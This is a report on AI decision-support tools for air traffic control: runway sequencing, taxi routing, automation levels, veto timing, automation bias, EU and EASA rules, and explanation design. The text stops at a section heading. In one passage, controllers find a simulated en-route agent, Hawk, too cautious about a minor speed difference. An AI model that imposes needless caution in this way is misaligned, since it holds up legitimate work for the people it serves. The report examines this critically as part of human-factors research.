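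The controller moves the pointer over an aircraft to see the second layer and clicks the aircraft's sequence number to open the third. An arrival at 140 knots covers 0.4 nautical miles in ten seconds and 2.3 in a minute, so the third layer is only suitable for quiet periods. The reading times are design targets, and Venditti and colleagues had tested only simple early prototypes with users when they published these targets.

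The link to the original theory is loose. In the theory, nearer events call for more concrete detail, but a controller with an aircraft about to land needs the shortest explanation because she has the least time. The designers mainly took the layering from the theory, and which layer is useful depends on the time available.

Fixed rules generate the wording of the explanations. In the 2025 design, an explanation gives an aircraft's expected time on the runway and, after a change, the call sign of the aircraft it has swapped places with. The controller learns the result but not the cause. "Approaching too fast" is more useful because she can check the aircraft's speed on the radar display. It still doesn't show how reliable the predicted landing time is, or whether the model has processed similar wind conditions before.

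### What the simulations tested

The developers first compared ISA's sequences with those controllers produced in exercises and asked controllers about the display and explanations. They then tested a real-time version in a tower training simulator, in eight sessions with tower controllers.

Controllers found the explanations clear but sometimes late. They saw ISA as an extra safety net for spotting conflicts early, but also found it a bit conservative and sometimes inefficient. ISA was partly meant to increase the number of aircraft a controller could safely handle, but Stroeve and colleagues give no figures for this. A safety review reports that two simulations showed a workload benefit, also without figures.

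The sessions did not test whether controllers notice a bad recommendation. Stroeve and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing wrong sequences in future simulations. Without such a test, the controllers' approval is hard to interpret, because they may stop looking for errors in a tool that is usually right. Kirwan co-wrote both the 2025 paper on the explanations and the 2026 assessment, so the assessment is not fully independent, although it openly states what is missing.

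The assessment sets out how a small prediction error could become dangerous. Suppose ISA predicts that an arrival is 150 seconds away and moves a departure ahead of it, and that the departure needs 90 seconds. Something near the runway distracts the controller, so she gives the take-off clearance 40 seconds late. That alone would leave 20 seconds to spare. If the arrival is really only 120 seconds away, but she acts at once, she has 30 seconds to spare. If both happen, the departure is 10 seconds short and the arrival has to go around. (The times are illustrative.)

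In a second scenario, the controller rejects ISA's advice to let an arrival go first. The arrival may have to go around if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, she has avoided an unnecessary delay. She cannot tell from the recommended order alone whether the prediction is right.

Three controllers who had used ISA also joined a one-day hazard review with its product owner and human-factors specialists. They considered what would happen if ISA missed a fast arrival, for example because radar data failed, or reported one that did not exist. The review covered how controllers interact with the display and postponed examining the data and software behind it. The separate safety review found that the team had not yet dealt with fuel emergencies, hijackings or possible military activity.

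Venditti and colleagues expected ISA to be demonstrated in a realistic environment by the end of 2025, which is level 6 on the nine-step technology readiness scale. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that it completed level 5 but not level 6, because the final simulations showed the design still needed changes.

The design team accepted a list of proposed remedies, including retraining the prediction model on data from real operations and adding an indicator of how certain each recommendation is. Real data would cover the winds and flying habits at Alicante better than a simulator can, but it would still contain few examples of rare conditions. A certainty indicator helps only if the stated certainty matches how often the tool is right. A model can give a wrong answer with high stated certainty in a situation unlike any in its training data, which is when the controller would most need a warning.

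### Sequences that keep changing

Frequent recalculation can make a sequence unstable. Suppose the software puts a departure ahead of an arrival whenever the predicted gap is at least 90 seconds. If the prediction wavers between 88 and 92 seconds, the order may reverse every few seconds, although nothing important has changed. Even six changes in ten minutes, each taking ten seconds to read, would take up a minute of the controller's attention.

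One remedy is for the software to change the order only if the new one is better by a set margin, such as 20 seconds, though it may then keep an order up to 20 seconds worse than the best. Another is to freeze the order of the next aircraft to use the runway. This would keep the controller's immediate plan stable but would have prevented ISA from moving the fast arrival. A tool with a frozen order therefore needs a separate way to warn that the order has become unsafe.

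Several recommendations for ISA can conflict with keeping the sequence stable. Stroeve and colleagues recommend updating sequences faster, making changes more prominent and explaining them earlier. An earlier explanation gives the controller more time to react, but it relies on a longer-range prediction, which is less certain and more likely to change. If the sequence is unstable, a more prominent display also makes each unnecessary change more distracting.

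Operators can measure instability before they introduce a tool by replaying recorded traffic and counting the changes. The result depends on how they measure the difference between two sequences, and Tang and Abbass compared several ways of doing this. If the first of four aircraft moves to the back, all four positions change, so the Hamming distance is 4. The Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, is 2, with one edit to remove the aircraft and one to reinsert it. The Levenshtein distance is closer to the controller's experience, since she has to understand only that one aircraft has moved.

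### Local knowledge and taxi routing

A controller often knows about a blockage before it is recorded in any database. She may also know that a certain airline's crews are slow to line up, or that the apron behind one stand is too narrow for two aircraft at once. ISA can partly account for this knowledge because it accepts whatever order she chooses and recalculates around it. But unless someone enters the blockage, later recommendations may again fail to account for it.

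Taxi-routing tools have the same problem in more places, because they plan the whole journey between stand and runway. ASTAIR (Auto-Steer Taxi at Airport) is a European research project on such a tool for large airports. It covers both aircraft taxiing under their own power and aircraft towed by tugs with the aircraft engines off. CORDIS reports that the project's software calculates conflict-free routes by managing vehicle speeds. At higher levels of automation, it could give taxi clearances itself. The project's coordinator, Cousy, told SESAR JU that he envisages AI handling routine taxiing under human supervision, with people and software working together more traditionally when something unexpected happens.

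Pilots taxiing on jet engines cannot yet follow such speed plans precisely. Over 600 metres, an aircraft taxiing at 20 knots instead of a planned 15 arrives about 20 seconds early, perhaps just as another is crossing. The plan would then have to be recalculated, or a controller would have to stop one of the aircraft. Tugs could hold a planned speed more closely, which is one reason ASTAIR combines routing with engine-off taxiing.

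According to SESAR JU, the project aims to let controllers adjust the routing rules themselves to bring in local knowledge. For instance, a controller could close a taxiway to heavy aircraft during building work. This is useful for a problem that lasts all afternoon, but a tug that breaks down for three minutes may be gone before the controller has entered a rule for it. The controller also has to remember to remove the rule. Otherwise, the software would keep planning detours around a clear taxiway, and the next controller on shift might not know why.

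The ASTAIR team tried the concept on a simulator in May 2025, with scripted traffic for Paris Charles de Gaulle and Amsterdam Schiphol and some unexpected events. *ASTAIR project* (2025), published by ENAC, the French civil aviation university that leads the work, explains that the session was meant to gather feedback, not to measure performance. The session therefore cannot show whether ASTAIR shortens taxi times or reduces workload.

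### Goals that differ from the controller's

The software may recommend an order that the controller would not choose, even when it has every relevant fact. ISA's goal is to free the runway as early as possible, which in the departure example favours M-M-H-H, finishing in 180 seconds. If each heavy carries 300 passengers and each medium 150, the average passenger then waits 110 seconds after the first take-off, compared with 90 for H-H-M-M, which finishes a minute later. The better order depends on whether the airport wants to free the runway sooner or reduce passengers' average wait.

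Controllers also have preferences that are harder to score. One may prefer an order with a slightly longer gap because a student pilot is on the approach, while another may keep aircraft in order of arrival because it is fair and easy to remember. Designers can add a weight for each concern, but someone then has to decide, for example, how many seconds of runway time to give up for fairness.

Tang and Abbass tried to learn such preferences from the sequences themselves, looking for rules in controllers' choices that could guide a support tool. They tested the idea on sequences from a known sequencing method instead of controllers' own, and found that a program could recover the method's behaviour from very little information. This is a useful first step, but a fixed method is more consistent than a person, and a sequence alone does not show whether the controller was being fair, cautious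 or forgetful.

The controllers who tried ISA noted that it did not adapt to their individual styles. Stroeve and colleagues list personalised recommendations as a possible improvement, but warn that personalisation could reduce ISA's value for safety and make teamwork harder if controllers' tools treat risk differently. At a shift handover, for example, the incoming controller might take over a sequence with tighter gaps than she would accept.

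Controllers may reject a recommendation even when it matches their own style. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined why controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions to traffic conflicts when they believed the solutions came from automation.

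## Deciding what the controller must be able to overrule

Controllers can easily reject a recommendation from a tool such as ISA, which leaves every clearance to them. If software issues the clearances itself, the controller has to notice a bad one and stop it before the aircraft moves. Whoever introduces a system therefore has to decide, for each function, what the software may do itself and how the controller can stop it.

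### Five ways to share a take-off sequence

Suppose a jet and a turboprop are waiting for the same runway. The software could show the controller when each will be ready and what wake separation applies. It could recommend that the turboprop go first. It could send the clearances to the crews after she approves that order, or send them unless she vetoes it within a set time. Or it could clear both aircraft without involving her.

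EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) sorts AI systems by what they do and how much authority the person keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. SESAR's scale, in the 2025 edition of the ATM Master Plan, runs from level 0 to level 5 and matches EASA's only roughly.

| What the software does | EASA level | SESAR level | What the controller must do |
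|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | 1A | 0 | Work out the order and clear each aircraft |
| Proposes an order | 1B | 1 | Judge the order and clear each aircraft |
| Acts after approval | 2A | 2 | Check the order before approving it, then watch the software carry it out |
| Acts unless vetoed | 2A or 2B | 3 | Notice each decision in time to stop it |
| Acts alone, with a person on call | 3A | 4 | Respond to an alert about traffic she may not have been following |
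| Acts alone, with nobody involved | 3B | 5 | Nothing during operation |

A system whose actions the controller can veto may fall under either EASA level 2A or 2B. At level 2A, the controller can check every decision and intervene in every action, so she keeps full authority. At level 2B, the software makes some decisions relatively independently and can reassign tasks between itself and the controller as traffic changes. She can still intervene in every action, but EASA describes her authority as partial. An applicant who is unsure which level applies has to assume the higher one.

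EASA's level describes the most a system can do and does not change during operation. A sequencing tool that only proposes during the day but clears aircraft at night is a level 2 system at all times. The level applies only to systems that contain a machine-learning model. The designers of the Digital Tower Assistant recommended a deterministic program, which would fall outside the 2024 scheme even though it sends clearances to pilots and would be no easier for a controller to stop than a machine-learning system. EASA (2026) has since proposed extending its paper to other techniques, including symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts.

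A low level is not enough to make a tool acceptable, because EASA also considers how serious a failure could be. That severity determines the software assurance level, and level 1 is the most demanding. For now, EASA will accept systems trained on labelled examples only if no part containing the learned model needs assurance level 1 or 2. A tool that only informs the controller could need one of those levels if a wrong display might lead directly to a collision.

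### How long a veto has to last

A veto is useful only if the controller sees the decision in time. Suppose she looks at the sequence at irregular intervals averaging 20 seconds, and needs five seconds to read a new order and decide. If the software waits w seconds before acting, the chance that she looks too late is e^(−(w−5)/20).

| Veto window | Chance that she looks too late |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 78% |
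| 20 seconds | 47% |
| 30 seconds | 29% |
| 60 seconds | 6% |

A sound or a blinking number would improve these figures, while a long radio exchange would make them worse. Lengthening the window helps, but the software then has to make its decision a minute ahead, when its predictions are less certain. If the controller has to press a button to approve the decision, a missed message delays an aircraft instead of releasing it, but a busy controller may get into the habit of pressing the button without checking.

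*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes DEMA, an assistant that Swedish researchers tried in an en-route simulator. Each message from DEMA had a timer, and if the controller did nothing before the timer ran out, DEMA took a preset action. Only two people tested it, and a few other air traffic control experts joined the discussion, so the study can show what worried them but not how often controllers would miss a message.

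The participants thought DEMA could coordinate a route near the sector's border. They objected to letting it resolve conflicts between aircraft, because any of the other pilots might ask for a new route and they did not know how DEMA would respond. They then designed a task they would delegate, in which DEMA monitors a flight and reports when a direct route no longer crosses a restricted area. The controller would spend about ten seconds checking that route for conflicts herself. The participants trusted DEMA to check the restricted area but not to check for conflicts, although both tasks used tools the participants already had. One assistant may therefore need different levels of authority for different tasks.

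### Four conditions for real oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, rejects the common assumption that a person in charge of an automated system will catch its mistakes. It warns that this assumption leads to unrealistic expectations and overreliance (EDPS, 2025). In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) likewise says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Oversight needs information, time, competence and authority, and a controller who lacks any of these may have only nominal control.

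At Haneda, the runway controller had a working radio and the authority to send the Airbus around, but lacked information and did not recall seeing the warning. A controller could also lack the information needed to overrule a sequencing tool that clears a turboprop for take-off because its data wrongly show an empty runway. If the controller's display takes "runway clear" from the same data, it will repeat the mistake, so the controller needs a second source, such as the camera picture.

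At LaGuardia, the controller knew about the fire truck but had only seconds to stop it. A take-off clearance also becomes hard to withdraw as the aircraft gains speed. An aircraft accelerating at 2 metres per second squared reaches 117 knots in half a minute, which is close to the speed beyond which a turboprop's crew would normally continue the take-off. Pressing a stop button on the software at that point would not stop the aircraft.

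Controllers most need their own skills when they have to take over from the software. A controller who has supervised automatic sequencing for a year might switch it off when it starts proposing impossible gaps. She would then have to order six waiting aircraft herself, with little recent practice. Participants in the DEMA workshop worried about this loss of skill, especially if the assistant handled most situations and left the difficult ones to the controller. The EDPS (2026) checklist for human intervention includes training on a system's limits and possible failures.

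A controller can also have the knowledge, time and skill to intervene but not the authority. For example, only the supervisor may be able to suspend the software, and the supervisor may be on the telephone. Managers can also weaken the controller's authority without changing the software. If they treat each rejected recommendation as a deviation that she must justify, she can still reject a bad one but has a reason not to.

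Good oversight cannot make up for a poor system. The EDPS says that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a design fault and should not go into service until the organisation has dealt with the risks. This advice is about automated decisions in general, but it suits a tower. If a sequencing tool proposes 200 orders a day and 5 per cent are unsafe, the controllers must catch ten a day. Even if they catch 99 per cent, one unsafe order will get through about every ten days.

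### What controllers miss when automation is usually right

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses something because the automation did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Complacency, which means checking too little because the automation is usually right, can lead to both.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simplified flight task. All the students had reliable gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students using it followed that advice about two-thirds of the time. These rates do not carry over to a tower, because controllers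 have more to lose than students and far more practice.

Experienced controllers make omission errors too. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman tested an aid that warned of conflicts in simulated en-route traffic. The aid improved detection and reduced workload when it worked. When it failed to warn of a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they had no aid.

Rovira and Parasuraman ran a similar en-route simulation in 2010 with twelve fully qualified controllers, each of whom worked four half-hour scenarios. Controllers detected conflicts faster and more accurately with a reliable aid than without one. Detection fell to 25 per cent with an aid that missed a conflict and to 50 per cent with one that raised a false alarm. With so few participants, two or three people could change these percentages considerably, but the direction matches the 2005 result.

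An imperfect aid can still be better than none, even given these findings. Suppose a controller detects 90 per cent of conflicts without an aid. With one, she detects 99 per cent of the conflicts it flags and 25 per cent of those it misses. If the aid flags 980 of 1,000 conflicts, she will miss about 25 in total, instead of 100 without it. But she will miss 15 of the 20 that the aid does not flag, instead of two. (Apart from the 25 per cent, these numbers are illustrative.) An aid can therefore improve overall detection while making the controller much less likely to catch the conflicts it misses.

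Being out of the loop is a related problem. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a car navigation task with five arrangements much like those for the take-off sequence: no automation, advice, action after approval, action unless vetoed, and full automation. When the automation failed, those who had used full automation took longer to decide. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well.

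A 2001 study by Metzger and Parasuraman suggests that this also happens in air traffic control. Controllers who only monitored simulated en-route traffic detected conflicts later than those who actively controlled it. That supports leaving some of the sequencing to the tower controller, even when the software could do all of it.

No comparable experiment tested a tower controller with a sequencing tool. The problem could be smaller in a tower, because the controller can see the aircraft as well as the software's output. It could also be worse, because a landing and a departure may leave her only seconds to notice an error.

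### Automation that adapts to the controller

Adaptive automation changes how much it does as conditions change, whereas a fixed level of automation has to suit both the busiest hour and the quietest. Supporters want adaptive automation to take over routine tasks when the controller is overloaded and return them when traffic is light, so that she stays in practice and aware of the traffic.

The European CODA project designed such an assistant for en-route controllers. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes its three modes. In manual mode, it monitors and informs the controller. In light mode, it recommends an action and waits for confirmation. In strong mode, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

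CODA chooses a mode based on the traffic, the controller's tasks and her estimated mental state, using both current values and short-term forecasts. It estimates her mental state from sensors that record brain activity, skin conductance and pulse. The display shows which tasks belong to the controller and which to the assistant. The controller is always responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and CODA may take over only tasks that its designers classify as non-critical.

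Veyrié and colleagues separate preventing collisions, which a controller may never delegate, from keeping traffic orderly, which she may delegate in part. That boundary would be harder to draw in a tower, because the two tasks overlap on a single runway. For example, putting a turboprop behind a jet changes the wake separation and the gap before the next landing as well as the order.

The reported results are encouraging but vague. In *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on CODA, write that simulations showed adaptive automation could balance workload, preserve situational awareness and sustain trust. They give no figures and do not say how many controllers took part. The evaluation combined physiological, behavioural and self-reported measures into one score, which could rise even if awareness fell. Veyrié and colleagues are more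 cautious. They describe an early design shaped by workshops with controllers, do not claim a gain in capacity, and call the project's separate validation results preliminary.

One objection is that a busy controller also has to keep track of which tasks the assistant is handling. If it takes over a task when her workload peaks and returns it four minutes later, she has to notice two changes when she has the least attention to spare. If the workload estimate hovers around a threshold, the mode could also switch back and forth. The designers try to prevent this with forecasts and explicit rules for each change.

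The estimate can also be wrong. If a controller is overloaded in five minutes out of a hundred, and the sensors detect 90 per cent of those minutes but also flag 10 per cent of the others, they will flag about 14 minutes, and she will be overloaded in only about a third of them. A controller might prefer a button for requesting help, which researchers call adaptable automation because the person starts the change. But the missed reminders in the DiTA trial suggest that an overloaded controller may not press it.

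### European law in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, though it does not apply directly to a typical tower tool. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, adds that providers must build in constraints the system cannot override and ensure that overseers have suitable skills and authority. The article therefore covers information, competence and authority but does not list time as a separate condition.

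A system can count as high-risk in two main ways. Its use can be listed in Annex III, which covers safety components in road traffic but does not mention air traffic control. It can also be part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I. Section B of that annex includes Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation law, but only for unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely. On this wording, a sequencing tool for a tower falls under neither annex.

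Under Article 2(2), most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply even to products in Section B. Article 108 instead amends the aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, such as those on air traffic management. This duty falls on the Commission, so it will affect tower operators only through later aviation rules.

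*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and kept this arrangement. The new Article 2(2) still does not apply Article 14 to products in Section B, though it adds a provision on testing them in real conditions. The recitals, which give the reasons for the amendments, mention no change to Article 14 itself. The high-risk requirements for Annex I products now apply from 2 August 2028, while Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. The amendments also extend the Commission's duty to more parts of the aviation law, including those on aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

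The new definition of a safety component could matter more to suppliers. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Under the recitals, performance optimisation and service efficiency are not safety functions. A runway incursion alert clearly qualifies. A supplier might argue that a sequencing tool only improves efficiency. The tool could still qualify if a spacing error would endanger an aircraft, and that risk is harder to dismiss when the software has more authority.

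A tool like CODA could also come under the Act as an emotion recognition system. Annex III includes systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, and the Act bans them at work except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, but it is less clear whether stress would count as one. An operator planning to use biometric sensors should get legal advice before buying them.

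### EASA's proposed rules

EASA has begun turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules but had not finished by late 2026. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act's high-risk requirements. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. EASA's September 2026 conference paper still describes the first as a proposal and does not list the second among its recent work.

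EASA's terms of reference list the rules the project may affect, including those on air traffic services, controller licensing, ground equipment and aerodromes. The final text could therefore change how an operator approves a tower tool and trains the people who use it.

Until then, the 2024 concept paper is the most detailed indication of what EASA expects. In it, EASA asks applicants to involve users in design and testing, classify the system, assess its safety and provide explanations suited to the person using them. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the paper, which also covers level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. The consultation ran until 12 August.

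EASA's remote-tower guidance predates both the level 2 guidance and the NPA, but Regulation 2017/373 is already binding on European providers of air traffic services. It requires them to assess the safety of a change to their systems and to allow for uncertainty when they compare its risks with their safety criteria. If a provider lets software issue take-off clearances and its safety case depends on the controller stopping the software in time, the assessment would have to show that she can.

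### The United States and the United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has an equivalent of the AI Act. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a regulation, and deals mainly with aircraft. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which keep changing. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people and organisations.

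The UK CAA's 2024 AI strategy is based on the government's five general principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. The UK also kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 after leaving the EU, so a British provider must assess the safety of a new tower tool in much the same way as a European one. Neither the American roadmap nor the British principles specify when software may issue a clearance or how long a controller must have to veto it.

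### Who answers for the decision

A controller may have to explain why she followed a wrong recommendation without checking it, or why she rejected a correct one and an aircraft had to go around. IFATCA's policy on automation therefore asks authorities to define clearly the legal responsibilities of controllers who work with automated systems. The federation also wants controllers to remain the central element of air traffic control, so it is not asking for all responsibility to pass to the software.

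EASA's concept paper leaves accountability at levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice, with the user accountable throughout level 2. This is reasonable when the controller issues every clearance, but harder to defend at level 2B, where she has only partial authority but keeps full accountability. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they could only partly control. EASA says that level 3 will need separate consideration, but the problem already arises at level 2B.

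When one person is accountable, everyone knows who must act. If responsibility were divided among the controller, the provider and the supplier, each might assume that another was checking. But the controller can be responsible for the clearance without being responsible for everything that informed it. For example, a provider could state in writing that it is responsible for the accuracy of the predicted landing times, and that the controller is responsible for acting on any conflict she could reasonably have seen.

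International procedures already relieve the controller of responsibility in one case. When an aircraft's collision-avoidance system issues an order to climb or descend, the pilot must follow it, even against the controller's instruction. Once the aircraft departs from its clearance, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The rule works because the order is compulsory and the moment of transfer is clear. A sequencing recommendation has neither feature, since the controller may accept it, change it or not notice it.

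EU Regulation 376/2014 gives controllers some protection by requiring a "just culture", in which employers do not punish staff for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, though they may act on gross negligence. The regulation does not stop a national prosecutor from bringing charges. Records of what the software displayed, and for how long, could help show that a controller had no real chance to intervene. The same records could also make controllers defensive. If the log marks every rejection but counts silence as agreement, a controller may follow the software to protect her career even when she doubts that it is the safer choice for the aircraft.

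## Choosing what to explain, when and in what form

Controllers with the authority to reject a recommendation still have to recognise a bad one. An explanation can help if it gives them something to check and appears while they have time to check it.

### Four things to explain

Suppose a sequencing tool recommends that a turboprop take off before the next arrival. The take-off needs a gap of 90 seconds, and the tool predicts that the arrival will reach the runway in 100. An explanation could cover any of the following:

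- **The traffic situation:** "Runway clear, arrival 3.9 miles out."
- **The recommendation:** "Turboprop first, 10 seconds to spare."
- **The model's internal workings:** "High groundspeed took 18 seconds off the predicted landing time."
- **The uncertainty:** "Landing expected in 75 to 125 seconds."

The traffic line lets the controller spot wrong data, for example if the camera shows a vehicle on the supposedly clear runway. The recommendation line lets her judge the plan, but makes it sound safer than it is. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the gap will be too short about one time in four. The range in the last line shows her this risk. The groundspeed line is mainly useful to an engineer.

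Zou and Borst (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*. Operational transparency covers the system's solution, its goal and the expected result. Engineering transparency covers how the system searched for solutions and compared them. Domain transparency connects the two by showing the limits any solution must meet, such as the 90-second gap. A controller can check an order against that limit without knowing anything about the algorithm.

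Zou and Borst surveyed twelve licensed controllers and twelve drone experts about an imagined system that routes drones around aircraft near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. The participants rated 20 pieces of information for usefulness. Both groups preferred operational to engineering information. One controller wanted to know why the system had chosen a route and what its disadvantages were, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." More than a quarter of the controllers would never display the algorithm's inner workings.

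Engineering information scored higher in a scenario where the system failed to find a route, probably because participants wanted to know what had gone wrong. It scored lowest when many drones were flying. A tower might therefore keep this information off the main display but make it available after a failure to the controller or, if the controller is busy, to a supervisor or engineer.

The groups also differed over probabilities. Drone experts liked to see the probability that two aircraft would come too close, but one controller objected that air traffic control does not work that way. A range of times may suit controllers better, because they can compare it directly with the gap they need. All these answers are opinions, given by people who did not have to control the drone traffic in question.

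### What each form shows and how it can mislead

The same recommendation can appear on the display in several forms.

| Form | What the controller can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted aircraft | Whether the system has considered the right traffic | Anything the system failed to detect has no highlight |
| Displayed plan | What should happen next, and where | The line may show a plan that the system never calculated |
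| Rejected alternatives | Why another order scored worse | The display may include only poor alternatives |
| Heat map | Which options the system rates as good or bad | Sharp colour boundaries can hide uncertain predictions |
| Feature scores | Which inputs affected the prediction most | A high score need not correspond to a cause in the traffic |
| Text | A stated reason, such as an arrival's speed | The reason may be plausible but not the one the system used |

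A controller who questions a recommended order usually has another one in mind, so explaining why the tool rejected that alternative is often the most direct answer. In the earlier example with two heavy and two medium aircraft, she might wonder why the tool didn't send both mediums first. The explanation "Heavy would miss its slot by 60 seconds" answers her question, and she can check the slot time herself. The tool should compare its choice with the order she prefers if it can identify that order, and otherwise with the best order it rejected.

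European research projects have used different forms of explanation for the same task, resolving conflicts between aircraft in flight. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes two displays from the ARTIMATION project. One was a heat map that used green or red to mark the solutions its algorithm had explored. The other was a storyboard with a timeline of the aircraft's path, a less efficient alternative and instructions for acting later. MAHALO used a diagram of the possible solutions and added text in one version. TAPAS mostly used tables of predicted distances and outcomes, according to Zou and Borst.

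ARTIMATION also tried feature scores on predicting take-off delays, a task closer to tower work. Red bars marked factors that increased the delay and green bars marked those that reduced it. Controllers found one of the three scoring methods more usable than the others, but criticised all three for not explaining why the chosen factors mattered operationally.

SHAP, one of those methods, illustrates the problem. It splits a prediction into an average and a contribution from each input:

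prediction = average + sum of the contributions

If arrivals at this point take 120 seconds on average, the scores might be −18 for groundspeed, −5 for wind and +3 for the parking stand, giving a prediction of 100 seconds. A parking stand cannot slow an aircraft on approach, but the model may have learned that aircraft bound for that stand belong to an airline whose crews fly slower approaches. The score would then describe the model correctly but give the controller nothing to check on the approach.

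### Reasons the system did not use

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. ISA uses fixed rules to write its reasons, separately from the optimiser that chooses the order. Suppose a similar tool moves an arrival forward because a departure's slot has changed, but its text rule detects that the arrival's speed is high and prints "approaching too fast". The controller confirms the speed and accepts the wrong reason. She may then wrongly expect the old order to return when the arrival slows down.

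Engineers can test a stated reason by removing it and rerunning the calculation. If the order stays the same with the arrival at normal speed, the speed did not decide it alone. However, this test can also reject a true reason. If the speed and the slot were each enough to change the order, removing only one has no effect, so engineers should also try removing both.

Feature scores need similar care. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a neural network to steer one simulated aircraft across a square grid, 40 nautical miles on each side, around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the network estimated the long-term reward, Q, of turning left, turning right or flying straight on. The researchers then calculated the saliency of each input:

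saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

The score measures how much a slight change in the input s would change the estimate for the best action. Near the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates had the highest scores, which the researchers interpret as the system concentrating on avoiding it.

The scores do not fully support that interpretation. The zone stayed in the middle of the grid, so the network could have learned which aircraft positions to avoid without using the zone's coordinates as information. A high score shows that moving the zone would change the estimate, but not that the network would steer around a zone in a new place. Testing that would require moving the zone. The work was a first experiment on a toy problem, with no controllers involved.

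Written explanations can be the hardest kind to doubt. Fennedy and colleagues see potential in conversational displays that let controllers ask follow-up questions. A language model could answer fluently, but its answers may describe a calculation the optimiser never made unless they draw on the optimiser's limits and results.

### How controllers judged two en-route agents

NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing software agents that propose clearances for en-route traffic. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents handle a simulated sector.

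One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one clearance at a time. The other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. After discussions with controllers, the researchers chose two kinds of explanation. The display highlighted the "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that limits what the selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. It also showed Falcon's plans as lines on the map. For Hawk, controllers could infer from the list of past clearances whether they were consistent with a plan. Drawing a plan line for Hawk would have misrepresented how it works, because Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance.

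The highlights helped controllers find faults in Hawk's decisions. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers thought Hawk was being too cautious. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept giving an aircraft headings when the aircraft could have returned to its own navigation.

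Controllers found Hawk easier to read than Falcon. They valued Falcon's complete plans, but one remarked that the display was "a lot to interpret", because it also showed Falcon's plans for all the other flights. Designers of tower displays face a similar choice of whether to show the next aircraft's position or the whole sequence.

Seeing the agents' decisions did not make the controllers trust them. One controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent that failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft and then repeated the mistake. An agent could keep aircraft safely apart and still lose controllers' trust by controlling in a way they considered poor. This is a good result for the explanations because they exposed real weaknesses, although an operator who measured success by controllers' trust in the tool would have counted it as a failure.

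The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. The controllers watched the agents without controlling the traffic themselves, so they had more time to study the display than they would at work.

### Trust learned from experience

Controllers also learn from using a tool when to doubt it. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed work in two British air traffic operations rooms and in training simulators, and talked to twelve controllers and to instructors. The tools included software that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft.

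One controller estimated that at least half of the conflicts a tool displayed were never real, and described learning to weed them out. Another thought a tool was right 90 per cent of the time and knew which situations called for caution. Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for this knowledge of where a tool is more or less reliable. Colleagues on the same shift pattern share it, and different teams use the same tools differently.

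A controller who knows that landing-time predictions are poor in a strong tailwind may not need the display to explain this every time. She still needs to see that there is a tailwind, and the tool has to behave consistently enough for her to learn the pattern. Retraining the model could replace the weakness she knows about with another, and she can't rely on experience to learn about rare faults.

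### When controllers want an explanation

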